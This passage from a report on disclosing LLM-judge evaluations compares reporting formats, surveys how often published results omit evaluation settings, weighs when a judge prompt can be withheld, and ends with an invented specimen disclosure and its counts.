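The post illustrates the fourth request with a system that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 74% to 89%, so another system that gets 87 right may be no better. The post also points to a report template from the US centre, but warns that templates need to stay flexible because rigid ones could encourage gaming.

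The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice carries more legal weight. Signing it is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act lets developers of the most capable models use it to show that they meet their legal obligations. According to *Best Practice*, Appendix 3 of the code's Safety and Security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result reflects the system and not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside test conditions) and reproducibility (others can obtain the same result).

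These requirements apply to the judge indirectly. Nobody can reproduce a model judge's verdicts without its prompt and version, and a judge that rewards formatting threatens internal validity. But a developer could show a regulator that it meets the requirements without publishing the judge's prompt.

### Formats that researchers propose

Research proposals differ mainly in what they document. Some describe the whole evaluation, while others describe only the judge or measure its behaviour.

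For *Evaluation Cards*, which has the widest scope, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and extracted 730 recommendations. They then built a system that combines data about models, benchmarks and individual results, so that readers can trace a score to its evidence. For "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH", for example, the system shows that the score is for accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-question version of MATH, and that the company Artificial Analysis reported it.

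The cards are filled in automatically from published sources because, as Reuel and colleagues note, forms that evaluators have to complete by hand have not been widely adopted. *Evaluation Cards* is a separate project from the earlier *EvalCards* (2025).

Because the platform collects information automatically, it covers only facts that are likely to appear in published material, and leaves decisions such as pilot runs to preregistration. The number of judge prompts that an organisation tried and rejected is usually not published, so a card would not include it. The reproducibility signal also relies mainly on the tested system's settings, such as its temperature, prompt template and output limit, so a result could include all of these without naming the judge.

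The adjudication statement that Epstein proposes covers only the judging. It is a short account with eight items:

1. The method, including how far the judge may depart from the rubric and whether it may abstain.
2. The exact judge, its settings and its harness, meaning the software that calls the model and handles failures.
3. The text of the rubric and the order in which the judge saw the items.
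4. Agreement within a panel, or the share of verdicts that change when another developer's model judges the same items.
5. The judge's share of the final score or of the variation in it.
6. The size of the human audit, who did it and how often they disagreed with the judge.
7. The number of verdicts behind each main conclusion.
8. The share of verdicts that change when the same judge repeats the task.

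A report should give the number of abstentions as well as the rule for abstaining. In Epstein's panel of models, any ruling with a confidence below 0.4 counted as "not sure". None of the 1,511 rulings had a confidence below 0.56, so the rule made no difference.

The harness, the program that calls the model, matters because it can change the model's judgments. When Claude Opus 5 judged the same actions through a plain request and through an agent session, 5.0% of outcomes differed. Some of that difference is chance, since repeating the agent session alone changed 2.9% of outcomes.

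Usami and colleagues propose a judge datasheet, which reports how a judge behaves in controlled tests. Some tests compare empty or identical answers, and others compare answers with known differences in quality. For the second kind, each task has five required points. The first answer covers none of them, and each later answer covers the same points as the previous one plus one more. The datasheet reports how often the judge picks the more complete answer for each difference in the number of points covered, and the smallest difference at which it does so at least 75% of the time.

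For ten tasks, the ladder takes only 210 pairs of answers, including pairs of equal quality, or 420 calls if the judge compares each pair in both orders. It needs no human labels, because the researchers know which answer covers more points. But because it ranks answers only by the points they cover, it can't show whether the judge's choices match people's preferences on real answers, where quality depends on more than that.

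A datasheet describes a judge with a particular prompt, so an organisation that edits its prompt would have to measure again. When Usami and colleagues gave a judge a stricter instruction about ties, they did not reuse its earlier result for empty and identical answers, because the new prompt might have changed that result.

| Item | *Best Practice* | Canadian post | Adjudication statement | Judge datasheet |
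| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge identity and version | Record version and provider | Publish version | Exact release, provider and harness | Names the judge |
| Full prompt | Record prompt templates | Publish judge prompt | Rubric text and order of items | Tests a stated prompt, and optionally a stricter one |
| Policy | Same rubric for every system | Rubric for human raters | Rubric, and freedom to depart from it | No item |
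| Settings | Record scoring settings | Publish score calculation | Temperature, output limit, reasoning setting, retries | No item |
| Aggregation | Document how item scores combine | Publish score calculation | Abstentions, ties, panel agreement, judge's share of score | Tie rate, and effect of a stricter tie rule |
| Human validation | Check a representative sample | State extent of human audit | Sample size, reviewers, disagreement rate | None needed for the ladder |
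| Logs | Keep judge logs | No item | Number of verdicts behind each conclusion | Share of readable, valid outputs |

None of the four has a separate item for the safety policy, so an organisation could follow any of them and still leave readers unsure whether a refusal counted as a success. The adjudication statement comes closest because it requires the rubric's text, but a rubric whose only criterion is that an answer be "safe" would satisfy it.

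The formats work best together because the adjudication statement records what the organisation did, and a datasheet adds evidence about position bias and ties that a description can't provide. Neither includes an estimate of the judge's error rates against human labels, which is needed to correct the win rate.

### What evaluations actually disclose

Reuel and colleagues applied their cards to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation their scheme covers.

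Developers reported less than outside evaluators. When both had published a result, the outside evaluators had filled in 16.6% of the reproducibility fields and the developers 0.0%. Because the comparison covers paired reports, the gap can't come from developers choosing different benchmarks.

Independent checks of these results are rare, as 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings could explain many of these gaps, but readers can't check this if the reports omit the settings.

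The project's live site, EvalEval's *A reporting layer*, covers a larger collection of 134,652 combinations and shows better figures. In this collection, 78% of results leave at least one setup item undisclosed, most often the output length or the settings that control randomness, and scores from different parties diverge in 21% of cases. The improvement may not be real, because the site counts only the items that apply to each result and its mix of sources has changed, with developers' own reports making up just 8% of the collection.

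A blank field means only that the setting is missing from the collected record. The organisation may have disclosed it in an appendix or in code that the system didn't read.

These figures mostly concern the tested systems, and the evidence on judges comes from smaller reviews. Rao and Callison-Burch, Tang and Zheng, and Mei and colleagues found that papers often omit the tie rule, the judge's dated release or the instructions to human raters.

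Epstein's own adjudication statement discloses some of the same gaps that the paper criticises in other evaluations. The exact releases of both judges, their temperature and their reasoning settings were not recorded. The text of the prompts is available on request, and there was no human audit. Settings that nobody logged may be impossible to recover when the report is written, so the organisation should fill in its disclosure form before the test begins. Even an incomplete form lets readers see which details are missing.

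### When is it right to withhold a prompt or policy?

Organisations have three main reasons for keeping parts of an evaluation private: misuse, contamination and optimisation against the judge. Each justifies withholding something different.

The strongest reason to withhold evaluation material is that it could be misused. A test of knowledge about biological weapons may contain correct answers that would help an attacker, and a record of successful attacks on a model's safeguards is close to a set of instructions for repeating them. The AAIMES Network advises evaluators to withhold such material and describe how they created and validated the dataset, if necessary with harmless synthetic examples. The judge's prompt can contain the same dangerous details, for instance in a reference answer or in examples of violations, but the organisation can remove those passages and publish the rest.

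Contamination occurs when test questions end up in the training data of later models. A high score may then reflect memory instead of ability. The Canadian post recommends keeping part of the test private as a control. If a system scores 88% on the public questions and 74% on private questions of equal difficulty, the gap suggests that it has seen the public ones. The post adds that developers can generate new training data from released questions, so only a large private share protects the test well.

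Organisations concerned about contamination have reason to withhold questions and reference answers, but not the whole judge prompt. General instructions such as "Prefer the more accurate answer and ignore length" reveal no test items.

A more serious objection to publishing the prompt itself is that developers could optimise their systems against the judge. A developer who knows that the judge gives a point for every cited source can train its system to add citations. The risk is real, because Roy and colleagues found that a model could exploit the wording of every rubric they compared.

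Keeping the prompt secret gives limited protection, however. A developer who can submit many systems and see their scores can learn what the judge scores highly without reading the prompt. Judges also share biases, so training a system to exploit one model's bias towards padding or headings may also work on another. And when a developer evaluates its own systems, it already has the prompt and the strongest reason to optimise for it, so secrecy only hides the prompt from other people who might find a flaw.

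An organisation can publish the prompt and still detect optimisation by judging a sample of answers with a second, unpublished prompt that applies the same criteria. If system A beat B in 62% of comparisons under the published prompt but only 51% under the private one, while results for other pairs moved by only two points, A's lead would probably depend on the wording of the published prompt. The organisation could also publish the prompt after a round of testing closes and write a new one for the next round, though results from the two rounds would be harder to compare.

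The Canadian post proposes different levels of disclosure for the public, trusted bodies such as government evaluators, and the developer of the tested system, who may need full details of a vulnerability to fix it. Rankings need a different rule for developers, because developers would optimise against the judge. A trusted outside body should see the full prompt and private questions, while any information given to one developer should go to all competing developers at the same time.

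Tiered disclosure also lets the public check that a withheld document existed before the test. Before testing, the organisation can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Any later change to the file produces a different code, so the trusted body can confirm that it received the original version. The hash doesn't show whether the policy is sensible, so someone outside the organisation still has to read it.

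Evaluators should specify what they withhold and why. Readers can assess the reason in a statement like "We withheld 400 questions to limit contamination, and an outside evaluator has them." If a report states only that "the judge prompt is proprietary," readers can't assess the reason and should give a close ranking from that report little weight.

### When the judge changes or disappears

Even with the complete prompt, others may not be able to repeat an evaluation, because the judge model can change. Most organisations use a judge that runs on a provider's computers, and its name may refer to whichever version the provider currently offers. The provider can also retire the model.

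Epstein's study used a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. That version's name can refer to different releases over time, and the paper warns that an exact rerun may be impossible. If the model was updated between the first runs and the repeats, the effect of the update can't now be separated from the judge's ordinary randomness.

A fixed release helps but isn't enough on its own. According to guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, two providers can offer the same model with materially different abilities. One may accept only shorter texts, or store the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. A report should therefore name the provider and the test dates as well as the release.

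An organisation can detect changes in a judge by having it judge a fixed set of answer pairs again at intervals. In an invented example, a judge changes 4% of its verdicts on 500 pairs when retested the same day. Six months later, 11% of its verdicts differ from the originals. The seven-point increase has a margin of error of about three points, so the judge or the way the provider runs it has probably changed. The organisation should then check whether the changed verdicts favour one system.

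This problem arises continually on leaderboards. If the judge compared system A with the baseline in March and system C in October, a change in the judge could put C ahead even if the two systems are equally good. An organisation that has saved A's answers can avoid this by having the current judge reassess them. When it replaces the judge, it should run the old and new judges on the same pairs while both are available and publish both rankings.

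When a judge is no longer available, researchers can still use its saved verdicts to recalculate the win rate, try a different tie rule and compare individual verdicts with human ones. However, they can't use those verdicts to determine how the judge would have assessed a new system.

A judge with downloadable weights remains available even if its developer retires it, because anyone can keep a copy. Evaluators still need to record the software and numerical precision, since *Best Practice* considers faulty set-ups a particular risk when evaluators run models themselves. An open model may also be a less accurate judge than the best hosted one. For a leaderboard that has to last for years, the organisation could use the hosted model for its main result and the open one as a permanent point of comparison.

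*Best Practice* recommends giving evaluations three-part version numbers. The first number changes with the design, the second with smaller adjustments, and the third with bug fixes. Replacing the judge or its rubric changes what the test measures, so it should raise the first number even if the questions stay the same.

### A specimen disclosure

Everything in this example is invented. An organisation has compared two customer-service assistants, A and B, on 1,000 requests.

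Based on the judge's verdicts, A's win rate against B was 56% (95% interval 53% to 59%), counting ties as half a win. After correction with human verdicts, it was 51% (46% to 56%). The evaluation doesn't establish which assistant customers would prefer.

| Item | Disclosure |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The score estimates which answer adult customers prefer. It doesn't measure accuracy separately. |
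| Judge | Arbiter 3, release of 14 September 2026, which its developer hosts. We called it directly from 12 to 14 October 2026. |
| Prompt | Appendix 1 contains the full text, the layout of the answers and the program that reads the verdict. |
| Choice of prompt | We tried three prompts on 60 other requests and chose the one that agreed best with people. A's win rates on those requests were 53%, 55% and 58%. We fixed the prompt before the main test. |
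| Policy | Appendix 2 contains version 1.2, dated 3 October 2026. An answer that reveals another customer's data loses. An unnecessary refusal loses to a helpful answer. A partial refusal earns credit for the help it gives. If both answers break the privacy rule, the result is a tie. |
| Settings | Temperature 0, medium reasoning effort, a limit of 1,000 output tokens and one retry after an unreadable output. |
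| Aggregation | The judge saw each pair in both orders. Conflicting verdicts count as a tie. |
| Raw verdicts | A won 470 pairs, B won 350 and 175 were ties. Five pairs had no readable verdict, and we left them out. Without ties, A's win rate is 57%. |
| Human validation | We drew 200 of the 995 readable pairs at random. Three paid adult customers judged each pair without seeing the systems' names or the judge's verdict. The majority decided, and three different votes counted as a tie. Appendix 3 gives recruitment, pay, instructions and individual votes. |
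| Consistency | On a same-day repeat of 200 pairs, 8 verdicts changed (4%). |
| Second judge | A model from another developer gave A a raw win rate of 51%. |
| Known biases | The longer answer won 61% of the judge's decisive verdicts and 55% of people's. |
| Relations | Arbiter's developer built neither assistant. B's developer says it used no Arbiter outputs in training. For A, this is unknown. Neither developer paid for the test. |
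| Logs | We have published the answers and judge outputs for 600 requests, and kept the rest. |
| Withheld | We withheld 400 requests to limit contamination. A government evaluator has them, and Appendix 4 gives the hash of the file. |
| Future changes | The provider plans to retire this release in April 2027. We will run its replacement on the 200 human-labelled pairs before using it. |

The disclosure also prints the counts behind the human validation:

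| | Judge: A | Judge: B | Judge: tie | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People: A | 66 | 7 | 11 | 84 |
| People: B | 18 | 54 | 8 | 80 |
| People: tie | 10 | 9 | 17 | 36 |
| Total | 94 | 70 | 36 | 200 |

Raw agreement is 68.5% and kappa is 0.50. The judge chose A in 79% of cases where people preferred A, and B in 68% of cases where people preferred B. On these 200 pairs, A's win rate was 56% with the judge and 51% with people. The corrected result uses PPI++ with a weight of 0.47 on the judge. Because the judge also gave A a 56% win rate on the other 795 pairs, the correction leaves the human figure of 51% almost unchanged.
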